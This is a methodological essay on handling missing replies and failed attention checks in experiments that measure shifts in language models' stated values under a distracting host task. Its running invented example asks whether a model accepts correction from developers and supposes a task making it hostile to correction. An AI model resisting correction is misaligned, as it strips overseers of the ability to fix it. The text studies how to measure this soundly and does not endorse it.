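Suppose a questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5, and no answers are missing when it is given alone but 30% are missing when it is given during another task. The range of possible shifts in the mean is then 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points wide. If only 2% were missing during the other task, it would be 0.08 points wide. A researcher looking for a shift of 0.3 points can use this formula before the experiment to see how many failures the design can tolerate.

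The usual complaint about these bounds, that they are too wide to be useful, has less force for rating scales than for many other measurements. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried the idea on surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned it because the bounds were too wide. A missing answer on a five-point scale can be off by four points at most, whereas *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) applies such bounds to the value of families' farm animals, where a missing figure could be anything from $0 to about $59,300.

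Even a modest share of missing answers can leave a small effect very uncertain. In *AMEL*, where models judged items either alone or after a run of earlier verdicts, the parser could not read 7% of the replies. Dropping these gave an overall effect of −0.17 standard deviations. Filling the gaps in the way that most weakened the effect gave −0.025, and filling them in the way that most strengthened it gave −0.32. The effect stays negative across this range, but its largest possible size is more than ten times its smallest. Both extremes are implausible, since every missing answer would have to push in the same direction.

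*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) proposes a compromise, which is to assume that only some of the failures depended on the answer. Suppose 30 of the 60 failures were unrelated to the answer, so those missing answers have the same average as the readable ones, 3.71, while the other 30 could be anything. The average under load then lies between 3.31 and 3.91, and the change between −0.69 and −0.09. This range excludes the true change in the example, which is zero, because the assumption treats too many failures as unrelated to the answer. An unchanged average is possible only if at least 45 of the 60 failures depended on the answer. Reporting that threshold is more useful than defending an assumed share, because readers can judge whether 45 out of 60 is believable.

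The bounds describe the effect of giving the model the host task, proofreading. If the model ignored the proofreading in some runs, they do not bound the effect of doing it. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) makes the same point about trials in which people don't follow their assigned treatment.

### Trimming bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds, which apply only to the change in answers among runs that would have been readable in either condition.

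In the example, all 200 replies were readable alone and 140 during the host task. If load can only make replies less readable, the 140 readable replies under load all belong to this group. So do 140 of the 200 replies given alone, but the researcher can't tell which ones. Lee's method tries both extremes:

- Remove the 60 highest replies given alone. This leaves 40 fives and 100 threes, an average of 3.57.
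- Remove the 60 lowest. This leaves 100 fives and 40 threes, an average of 4.43.

The average under load was 3.71, so the change lies between 3.71 − 4.43 = −0.71 and 3.71 − 3.57 = +0.14 (with rounding at the end). If some replies fail in both conditions, the share to remove from the more readable one is

share removed = 1 − (readable rate under load / readable rate alone)

With rates of 70% and 95%, for example, the researcher removes 26% of the readable replies given alone.

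*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with people, reports bounds that supported the direction of the estimated effect in one task but not in another. In the first task, the treatment lowered scores by 4.96 points. Removing 23.7% of the control group's results gave bounds of −7.01 to −3.34, so the effect was still negative. In the second, the estimate was a gain of 0.77 points, but removing 29.3% gave bounds of −1.58 to +1.90, so the effect could have been positive or negative.

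The method assumes that load never makes a reply readable that would have failed without it, but this may not hold. In *AMEL*, the parser failed on 9.7% of the replies to items given alone, but on only 6.3% to 7.4% of those that followed earlier verdicts. Perhaps the earlier verdicts served as examples of the format. A host task that contains many short, well-formed replies could have the same effect on a questionnaire.

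If load improves readability throughout, the researcher can reverse the assumption and trim the loaded replies. A mixture is harder to handle, because load might make some replies to one probe readable and some replies to another unreadable, and the overall rates would show only the net effect. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the original method requires the effect on responding to have the same direction for everyone. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) discusses ways to relax this requirement, including a version in which the direction can differ between groups with different recorded characteristics. Before trimming anything, the researcher should at least compare readability with and without load for each model, probe and wording.

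Trimming also can't detect a change that happens only in the runs that fail. If the host task made the model hostile to correction only in those 60 runs, the trimming bounds would be the same. The worst-case bounds allow for this, which is a good reason to report both.

### Asking again

It is easy to retry a failed answer with a language model. The simplest way is to resend the same prompt in a fresh copy of the session until a readable answer arrives, but this reproduces the bias of dropping the failures. In the example, each attempt has a 25% chance of producing a readable 5, a 45% chance of a readable 3 and a 30% chance of failing. If the program repeats every failed attempt, 25/70 of the final answers are fives, and the average is 3.71 again. The bias is also harder to notice because the data now look complete.

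If the length limit caused the failure, continuing the interrupted reply is better than starting a new one, because the text already leads toward a particular answer. This won't always work, since the replies Hung looked at that had hit the limit in a pilot were off task and hadn't just run out of room.

The researcher can also send a follow-up message in the same session, such as "Please reply with one number from 1 to 5." This may recover the 50 fives and 10 threes. But the follow-up interrupts the host task, repeats the scale at the end of the text and shows the model its own failed reply, so the model gives its second answer under a lighter, or at least different, load. The follow-up may also sound like criticism, and many of the models in Wu's experiment changed their choices when asked to reconsider.

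A fair comparison requires sending the follow-up after every reply in both conditions, readable or not, and comparing first answers with first answers and second answers with second answers. If the follow-up were sent only after failures, only the model doing another task would receive it in the example, because the probe alone produced no failures. If the follow-up lowers the average from 4.0 to 3.8 when the probe is given alone, the answers recovered after failures may be too low as well.

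### Weighting

Weighting makes some readable answers count for more, to make up for similar answers that are missing. Suppose the 200 copies in each condition used two wordings of the probe, a longer one in 120 copies and a shorter one in 80. In both conditions, the model's intended answers are 100 fives and 20 threes to the longer wording, and all threes to the shorter. During the host task, half the replies to the longer wording fail, regardless of the answer, and none of the replies to the shorter wording do.

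This produces exactly the gaps in the example, 50 fives and 10 threes. But the researcher knows which wording each copy received, so each of the 60 readable replies to the longer wording can count twice:

(2 × 50 × 5 + 2 × 10 × 3 + 80 × 3)/200 = 4.0

Weighting removes the false shift. If the wording had nothing to do with the failures, every readable reply would get the same weight and the average would stay at 3.71. According to *Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes* (2020), weighting can deal with missing outcomes only to the extent that recorded variables predict them. It also fails if one kind of prompt never gets a readable reply, because there are no replies to give extra weight to.

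The most useful variables to record are those that might affect both the answer and the chance of failure, such as the question's wording, the order of the options, the point in the host task when the question is asked, and the model version.

### Imputation

*Imputation* fills each gap with an estimate. In the example, filling the gaps with the most common readable answer, 3, gives an average of 3.5, which is further from the true average than the result of dropping the gaps. Filling them with answers drawn from the replies given without load gives about 3.8, but this assumes load had no effect on the missing answers, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

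*Multiple imputation* fills the gaps several times with different plausible values and combines the results, so that the margin of error includes the uncertainty about the missing answers. Holtdirk and colleagues tested it on 140 opinion questions from American surveys. For each question they took 500 people, deleted half the answers, and estimated how strongly the answer was related to political ideology. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the correct value, which should be about 95% of the time for a good method.

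| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the gaps | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Multiple imputation by a standard statistical method | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Imputation by gpt-oss-120b, shown 100 similar people | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |

Multiple imputation corrected for the gaps when they depended on recorded information, but not when they depended on the missing answers themselves. Filling the gaps with a language model worked no better. The results in the last column would probably be worse in a study of value shifts, because Holtdirk and colleagues estimated a relationship between two variables. Losing many high answers can leave such a relationship intact, but it lowers an average.

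Imputation can also produce a nearly correct average when the individual estimates are wrong. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, deleted answers from a hurricane survey of 946 Florida residents and used several methods to estimate them. Their preferred method, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average error of −0.12 points in the hardest condition. But they warn that errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and their language-model methods consistently guessed too low for the most vulnerable people. If a researcher fills gaps across a whole questionnaire, the errors on individual probes could cancel in the same way.

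### Modelling the answer and the failure together

A *joint model* estimates the answers and the chance of failure together, and allows that chance to depend on the answer. Economists have used such models since James Heckman's work on selected samples in the 1970s. These models can correct for answers missing not at random, but they need assumptions or additional data to establish how failure depends on the answer.

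If every missing answer was a 3 or a 5, each row of the next table would produce exactly 50 readable fives, 90 readable threes and 60 failures.

| Share of fives readable | Share of threes readable | Average under load | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 3.71 | −0.29 |
| 50% | 90% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 45% | 100% | 4.1 | +0.1 |

The data fit all four rows perfectly, so when a statistical model reports one of them, an assumption has determined which one, often through the form of the model's equations. This is easy to overlook because the output is a single estimate with a reasonable-looking margin of error.

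A joint model is more trustworthy if some variable changes the chance of failure without changing the answer. Studies of people rarely have such a variable, but an experimenter working with a language model can often create one by varying the length limit. The software usually enforces this limit by stopping the model, so a limit that the prompt doesn't mention can't affect what the model writes before the cutoff. The researcher could give a random half of the loaded copies a limit ten times as long. If the failures were cut-off replies, the average in that half would rise toward 4.0, and the false shift would be obvious even without a joint model. This wouldn't help with a model that replies with corrections to the manual, since a longer limit would only produce more corrections.

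### How two recent benchmarks tested their choices

The simplest safeguard is to run the analysis in several ways and see whether the conclusion changes. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) did this for *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios and had them choose between two acceptable actions that represented opposite values, such as obedience and personal freedom. Each model answered each scenario 30 or 50 times. They excluded refusals and unreadable replies and published the counts:

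| Condition | Missing replies | Scheduled replies | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,658 | 148,500 | 1.79% |
| Russian | 1,539 | 74,250 | 2.07% |
| Different temperature | 1,992 | 78,750 | 2.53% |

Only 51 of the missing English replies were explicit refusals, and most of the others were blank or unreadable. Didenko and colleagues do not treat a refusal as evidence of a model's values, partly because laws and safety policies differ between countries.

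They then filled the gaps with the model's most common answer to the same scenario. Their main measure was how consistent the ranking of the models was across different roles and topics, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Filling the gaps changed this measure by at most 0.0051. They also computed 48 versions of the results, varying whether they kept a duplicated scenario, how they averaged the answers, and whether they kept scenarios with fewer than five readable replies. None of the ranges they report was wider than 0.025.

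This is good evidence that the rankings were stable, but the imputation was a weaker test than it seems. In 38 cases, a model gave no readable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 English runs, so there was no most common answer to fill in. Those cases account for 1,140 of the missing replies. The researchers imputed 1,518 replies, which is exactly the number of other missing replies. The scenarios a model never answered, where the missing answers are hardest to guess, therefore stayed missing in both analyses.

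A ranking can also stay the same while every model's average changes. The models' scores differed between English and Russian by an average of 2.9 percentage points on one set of values and 3.6 on the other. With about 2% of the answers missing in each language, the worst-case range for a difference is nearly 4 points wide, so even this low rate of missing answers could matter for differences of that size.

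In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models predict how particular people had answered two large surveys. They reported accuracy twice, once excluding invalid replies and once counting them as failed predictions. The two figures were the same for models that always gave valid replies, but differed widely for some models that had to state a probability for every answer option.

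| Model and survey | Invalid replies | Accuracy, invalid excluded | Accuracy, invalid counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, American attitudes | 57% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, World Values Survey | 85% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, World Values Survey | 40% | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Only the lower of the two figures that Chen and colleagues call bounds is a true limit, because the missing predictions might have been more accurate than the rest. If all of Llama's invalid replies in the first row had been correct predictions, its accuracy would have been 0.79, though that is very unlikely. Counting failures as errors is reasonable for a tool that has to return a usable answer. It also did not weaken their main conclusion, that the models did no better than simple statistical predictors, because those predictors never fail to answer.

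A comparison between a loaded and an unloaded model has no such protection. Counting failures as errors would penalise the loaded model for its formatting and could create the difference the researcher is looking for. The equivalent of reporting both figures is to report the average with failures excluded, together with the worst-case range.

### What to report

The researcher should choose the main treatment of missing answers before seeing the results, and publish enough counts for readers to try a different treatment. The researcher should also report the rule used to recognise a missing answer. In their second dataset, Kashif and colleagues found that a search for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals written with a curly one. Fixing this raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76.

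Readable answers that failed an attention or comprehension check need a separate count because they are not missing. The table below gives the minimum for the 200-reply example, assuming all 60 failures were cut-off replies.

| What to report | Probe alone | During the host task |
|---|---|---|
| Replies requested | 200 | 200 |
| Readable scale answers | 200 | 140 |
| Refusals, by type | 0 | 0 |
| Format failures, by type | 0 | 60 cut off |
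| Provider errors | 0 | 0 |
| Probes with no readable answer in any run | 0 | 0 |
| Rule for asking again, and number of replies affected | Not used | Not used |
| Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | 0, 0, 100, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 90, 0, 50 |
| Average of the readable answers | 4.0 | 3.71 |
| Worst-case range of the average | 4.0 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Change, with failures dropped | | −0.29 |
| Change, worst-case bounds | | −1.1 to +0.1 |
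| Change, trimming bounds | | −0.71 to +0.14 |

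## When should a failed check exclude an answer?

A model can fail a check and still give a readable answer to the probe. If the model ignored the item, its answer is not evidence about its values, which is a reason to exclude it. But excluding these answers can bias the results if the host task causes the failures. The researcher then compares all the runs without load with only those runs under load that passed the check, and this selection can create an apparent shift in the model's answers or hide a real one.

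Suppose a researcher asks the probe about accepting correction 200 times alone and 200 times during the proofreading task (the numbers are invented). In each condition, the model considers that developers can be mistaken and answers 3 in half the runs, and answers 5 in the other half. The host task changes none of these answers. Each reply also contains a comprehension check, which the model always passes when there is no host task. During the proofreading, the model is more likely to confuse the statement with the mistaken corrections in the manual if it has just considered that developers can be mistaken. It fails the check in 60 of the 100 runs where it answered 3 and in 10 of the 100 where it answered 5.

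| Runs included | Fives | Threes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, all runs (all passed) | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Host task, all runs | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Host task, passes only | 90 | 40 | 4.38 |

Removing the failures makes the model look 0.38 points more willing to accept correction.

The same rule can hide a real change. Suppose the host task does turn 40 of the fives into threes, and the average falls from 4.0 to 3.6. If 80 of the 140 threes fail the check and none of the fives do, excluding the failures leaves 60 of each, and the average is 4.0 again.

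When a model fails a check but its answers are readable, the researcher has to decide whether to exclude them. An unreadable reply doesn't require this decision because it contains no answer to include.

### What happened when survey researchers dropped people

In political science, a *post-treatment variable* is anything measured after the experiment has begun to affect people. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading journals. In 35 of them, the researchers dropped people based on such a variable or controlled for one. In nine of the 75, the study's own results showed that the treatment had affected that variable.

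Montgomery and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary class that encourages students to vote. Afterwards, a researcher measures students' interest in politics and, among those with low interest, compares students who took the class with students who didn't. The class has raised the interest of students who were open to it, many of them from richer families, so the uninterested students who took it are mostly those least likely to vote anyway. The class can then seem to discourage voting. Controlling for interest made the two groups differ in family income, which nobody had measured.

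In a simple case, the error is

error = (effect of the unmeasured feature on the answer) × (gap in how common it is among the runs kept)

In the proofreading example, the unmeasured feature is whether the model considered that developers can be mistaken, which lowers its answer by 2 points. The model considered this in 50% of the runs kept without load and 31% of those kept under load, so the error is −2 × (0.31 − 0.50) = +0.38, which accounts for the entire false shift. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error. Montgomery and colleagues stress that the error can go in either direction and that its size depends on things the researcher usually can't observe.

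Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that excluding failures can bias a comparison even when they are equally common in both conditions, because different people may fail in each. (A *manipulation check* tests whether people took in what the experiment showed them.) If the model failed in 20 runs where it answered 5 without load and in 20 runs where it answered 3 under load, the failure rates would match, but excluding those runs would still move the averages apart.

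Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory had a 90% chance of success and that a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. They were then asked whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. The original researchers had dropped everyone who got this wrong and found clear majority support for a nuclear strike only in the 45% version. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was nearly the same in the 70% and 45% versions.

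Many of the dropped people had read the article but judged 70% to be much worse than 90%, while the answer key called the difference moderate. That judgment was part of how the article persuaded them. A check on a value probe can have the same flaw if it asks for a judgment, such as how serious the correction in the statement would be, so it is safer to ask who corrects whom.

Aronow and colleagues consider it acceptable to drop people who fail a check given before the treatment, since the treatment can't have affected whether they passed. The results then describe the people who passed. In surveys, though, early questions can change how people read what follows, and Blackwell and colleagues have studied this trade-off.

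This solution works less well for separating a language model's good runs from its bad ones. All copies of a session begin with the same text, and a copy that passes a check before the proofreading starts has no lasting advantage in attentiveness over one that fails. An early check can still show that a model, a statement or a wording is unsuitable, and the researcher can then remove it from both conditions.

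### Estimating the effect without dropping anyone

Nakamura and Imai use their three imperfect checks for a second purpose, which is to estimate a treatment's effect among attentive people while keeping everyone in the data:

effect among attentive people = effect in the full sample / estimated attentive share

If three quarters of people are attentive and the treatment lowers their support for something by 48 points, support in the full sample falls by 36 points, because the inattentive quarter doesn't react. Dividing 36 by 0.75 gives the 48-point effect on attentive people.

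The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets the treatment.
- On average, the treatment has no effect on people who would be inattentive with or without it.
- The treatment never makes an attentive person inattentive.
- Attentive people are more likely to pass each check, and errors on the three checks are unrelated among people with the same attention and background.
- The treated group includes both attentive and inattentive people.

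Nakamura and Imai applied the method to the experiment in which people read about a Ku Klux Klan rally. The table shows how much the article about public safety lowered support for allowing the rally, compared with the article about free speech.

| People included | Change in support |
|---|---|
| All 376 | −36 points |
| Those who passed the check just before the article | −41 points |
| Those who passed all four checks | −40 points |
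| Attentive people, as estimated by the new method | −48 points |

The margins of error overlap a lot (the last estimate could plausibly be from −62 to −34), so this isn't strong evidence that excluding failures gave the wrong answer. The experiment on spotting false news shows the effect of an overly strict rule more clearly. The new method estimated that 83.6% of people had taken in the tips. An older method divides the full-sample effect by the share who got all three questions right (65.6%), which makes the result about 27% larger.

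An experiment on load violates the assumption that the treatment never reduces attention. In the earlier example, the model took in the statement in only 80% of runs under load, and inattention alone lowered the average from 5 to 4.6. The correction would divide this fall of 0.4 by 0.8 and enlarge it to 0.5, although the true change among the attentive runs is zero.

Calling the unloaded condition the "treatment" doesn't solve this. The assumption about attention then holds, but the estimate covers runs that are attentive without load and inattentive with it, so it still includes the effect of inattention. The method also can't be used if every run in the treated group is attentive, which may well be the case without load.

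The first half of the method, estimating the attentive share under load, remains useful because it doesn't require the assumptions about the treatment's effect. Nakamura and Imai also provide a way to test the checks. If the checks detect the same kind of inattention, passing one should correlate with passing each of the others. No correlation between two checks across runs suggests that one of them detects nothing, or that attention hardly varied.

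Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, takes a different approach that needs no checks. Kim treats the distribution of scores as a mixture:

observed scores = (1 − e) × attentive scores + e × other scores

The researcher specifies a general shape for the attentive scores and leaves the shape of the other scores unspecified. The method then estimates the attentive average and the share e together. Kim tried it on a personality questionnaire completed by 394 online workers, 258 of whom passed both attention checks. The scores of those who failed clustered around the midpoint. On a scale from 0 to 1, average conscientiousness was 0.668 for everyone, 0.710 for those who passed and 0.701 by Kim's method. For agreeableness, the corresponding figures were 0.652, 0.688 and 0.645, so the method's estimate was slightly further from the passers' average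 than the plain average was.

The method works best when careless answers cluster on a few scores, as they would if a model answered 3 to everything in some runs. It can't separate careless answers from attentive ones when both are spread across the same range. It also counts anything that doesn't fit the assumed shape as careless, so if a model really did become neutral in a third of its runs, the method could classify those runs as careless.

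### Validity scales for models

Long clinical questionnaires include *validity scales*, which psychologists check before they look at the other results. These scales detect patterns such as answering "true" to everything, which would produce high scores for several disorders. A bad result on the validity scales makes the rest of the questionnaire uninterpretable.

In April 2026, Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted this idea to language models. Twenty models answered 524 questions with known answers. After most answers, the model had to say whether it wanted to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet on being right. Cacioli calculated six indices, named after clinical scales:

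| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers that it bets on |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models kept theirs |
| Fp | Share of correct answers that it withdraws |
| RBS | Withdrawal rate for correct answers minus withdrawal rate for wrong ones |
| TRIN | Share of its more common response, keep or withdraw |

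A model failed the screen if it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers. It also failed if it withdrew at least half of its correct answers, or at least half of those that most models kept, or if it withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. The four models that failed were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and a reasoning version of Qwen.

Cacioli also tested the rules on eight artificial response policies, which is a good idea for any exclusion rule. The screen flagged policies that always kept or always withdrew answers. It passed a policy that kept only correct answers, but also one that kept answers at random 80% of the time. Cacioli counted the second pass as correct because the policy was only mildly biased and a separate test could identify it. But this is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether the responses carry information, because the random policy's choices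 had nothing to do with the questions.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) replaced the paper in November and corrects several errors. Some of them affected the most striking result from April, that DeepSeek-R1 withdrew its correct answers and kept its wrong ones. R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions in one part of the test, but the software recorded each of these as "keep" and "bet" by default, and the scoring counted them as wrong. The string matching used in that part also marked many correct answers wrong, such as a formula for the golden ratio where the key gave its name.

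The corrected analysis leaves out that part of the test and uses a stricter rule, under which a model passes only if there is positive evidence that it keeps correct answers more often than wrong ones. The random 80% policy passed in about half of the simulated trials under the previous version and in 2% or 3% under the new rule. Of the 20 models, 15 passed, one failed (R1, for withdrawing 95% of its correct answers) and four were indeterminate. Cacioli chose the new rules using the same data, so they still need testing on other models.

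The verdicts also depended on which questions were used and how the models reported confidence. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time. R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen reasoning model had failed or been indeterminate with keep-or-withdraw questions, but their confidence tracked correctness well when they gave it as a number from 0 to 100. Three Gemma models had passed the screen but did poorly with numbers.

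All of this concerns reports of confidence, where the researcher knows which answers were right. Value probes have no correct answers, so the indices can't be copied directly, but the requirement for positive evidence can. A rule that excludes only identical answers would pass a model that picked between 4 and 2 at random, choosing 4 80% of the time. A better rule would require the answers to change when the content does, for example between a statement about accepting correction and one about resisting it.

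### Why human cut-offs do not transfer

Using a cut-off from research on people assumes that a model's normal answers look like a person's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested this assumption using 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work. They gave 37 models descriptions of real employees and had the models answer in the employees' place.

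The models used less of the scale than people did. The standard deviation of answers within one questionnaire averaged 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people. In pilot runs, several models had defaulted to the middle of the scale, so the researchers told them to use its full range, but the difference remained. For each model, a simple program learned to tell the model's questionnaires from the employees' almost perfectly.

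The smaller spread makes long runs of identical answers more likely. If answers are independent and follow a bell curve, two neighbouring answers would match roughly 36% of the time for models and 24% for people, given these figures. A run of six identical answers would then be about eight times as likely to begin at any given item for a model as for a person. A limit on run length that rarely flags an attentive person could therefore exclude many questionnaires in which the model had considered each item.

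Consistency measures would probably err in the other direction. In the models' answers, 67% of pairs of scales meant to measure different things were so closely related that a standard test could not clearly tell them apart, compared with 33% in people's answers. A model that gives every favourable statement a similar score will look very consistent, so a cut-off for inconsistency set for people may miss it.

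These models were playing other people, and the answers of a model answering for itself may have a different spread, which is another reason to set the cut-offs from the model's own answers without load. If a model gives up to nine identical answers in a row when the questionnaire is its only task, a run of nine under load isn't evidence of a problem.

In an early study that applied human standards, Ai and colleagues dropped five of 12 models for "unreasonable" answer sets. That label covered refusals, off-scale numbers and replies with no score, as well as flat or one-sided answers, so readers can't tell from it which problem each model had.

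Ai and colleagues then compared the remaining seven models with 16 people on two measures of consistency and dropped two more. Zephyr-7b and Mistral-7b scored 0.28 and 0.46 on a measure of whether answers within a trait pointed the same way, below the lowest human score of 0.49. On the other measure, both scored above the lowest person. A model with no settled view would fail the first measure even if it read every statement. The published formula may have made this worse, because it reverses answers on the 1-to-7 scale by subtracting them from 7 instead of 8. This turns a neutral 4 into a 3, which counts as leaning the other way.

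The main finding was that models' self-descriptions matched their choices in everyday scenarios in 57% of pairs, compared with 85% for people. Selecting the most consistent models should, if anything, have narrowed that gap, so the exclusions probably don't explain it. But in a study of load, the same kind of selection could remove the models that the host task affected most.

### Excluding an answer, a run or a model

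A researcher can remove a single answer, every answer from a run, or a model. The risks differ.

| What the researcher removes | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after a failed check on that item | Loses the least data | Items that are hard to follow under load disappear from one condition |
| Every answer from a run with failed checks | Catches a lapse that affected the whole questionnaire | One lapse removes many good answers |
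| A model, from both conditions | Treats both conditions alike | The results describe only the models that remain |

Removing individual answers can change what a scale measures. If the model fails most checks on reverse-coded items during the host task, the remaining answers come mainly from forward-coded items, and any tendency to give high numbers raises the score. The researcher should at least report how many answers each item lost in each condition.

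Removing whole runs becomes stricter as the questionnaire gets longer and includes more checks. Suppose an attentive model fails any one check by accident 5% of the time. A rule that removes a run after a single failure would exclude 5% of attentive runs if there is one check, but about 40% if there are ten. Removing whole runs also suits models less well than people, since a model's lapses may be brief.

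Removing a model is safest when the decision uses only replies collected without load. A model that answers 3 to every statement when it has no other task can't show a value shift, and dropping it from both conditions doesn't bias the comparison for the other models. Given Cacioli's results, the screen should use the same probe format as the main study. A model that passes without load but fails under load should stay in, because that failure is one of the study's findings.

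The same reasoning applies to a statement or wording that the model misunderstands even without load. Researchers can also exclude runs in which the software demonstrably went wrong, for instance by sending the wrong statement. They can identify these errors from the log of what the program sent, so neither the model's attention nor its answer can influence the decision to exclude a run.

A reply with a visible misreading, such as the 2 that referred to the corrections in chapter four, is harder to classify. Nobody would want to treat that 2 as an attitude, but excluding it still filters the runs in which the model was under load. It is better to give the reply a separate code, keep the recorded 2 in the first analysis, and treat the answer as missing in a later analysis.

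### A rule fixed in advance

Before collecting the main data, the researcher should write down the checks, how each will be scored, any cut-offs and the order of the analyses. The following rule builds on the survey research, but nobody has tested it on models under load.

The first analysis includes every readable answer, whether or not the model passed the checks. It estimates the *intention-to-treat* effect, which is how the host task changes the answers a user would receive. The comparison between the two conditions is fair, but the estimate combines changes in attitude with the effects of inattention and misreading.

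The second analysis breaks the same answers down by the number of checks passed. A count keeps more information than a single division into pass and fail. It is possible only for runs in which the probe and the checks share a reply. Suppose 200 replies in each condition contain the probe and three checks, with these invented results:

| Checks passed | Alone: replies | Alone: average | Host task: replies | Host task: average |
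|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 4.8 | 120 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.6 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | | 40 | 3.2 |
| All replies | 200 | 4.78 | 200 | 4.42 |

The average falls by 0.36 points, and most of the fall comes from the 40 replies that failed at least two checks. Their average of 3.2 is close to the 3 that random answers would give. This could be because the model sometimes stopped taking in the statements, but the table would look the same if the model had really become neutral and also found the checks confusing. The equal averages in the top row don't show which explanation is right either, because the 120 replies under load were more heavily selected than the 180 without it.

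The third part is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the result depends on the researcher's choices. Changing the exclusion rule gives three different results from the same replies:

| Replies included | Change under load |
|---|---|
| All | −0.36 |
| At least two checks passed | −0.06 |
| All three checks passed | 0 |

A researcher who chose the exclusion rule after seeing these figures could report a clear shift or none. If the researcher fixes the order in advance, the report includes all three figures, and the first remains the main result.

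The researcher can also treat the 40 doubtful answers as missing and calculate the change under different assumptions about what the model would have answered if it had taken in the statement. The change is −0.8 if all 40 answers would have been ones, −0.2 if they would have averaged 4.0, and zero if all would have been fives. Readers can then judge which assumption is believable.

Aronow and colleagues adapt the trimming bounds for missing answers to failed checks, without assuming that load can only make failures more common. Their version removes answers from each condition in proportion to the failures in the other, so its range widens quickly when failures are common in both. In the first example of this section, it puts the change between −0.15 and +0.92 for runs that would pass in both conditions. That range includes the true change of zero, while simply comparing the runs that passed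 gave +0.38.

Researchers can also test the entire procedure on artificial replies before using it on real ones. These replies can come from simple programs, such as one that always answers 3, one that answers at random, one that reverses the scale in a third of runs under load, and one that simulates a real half-point fall in attitude. If the procedure cannot distinguish the last two, it needs another check before the experiment begins.
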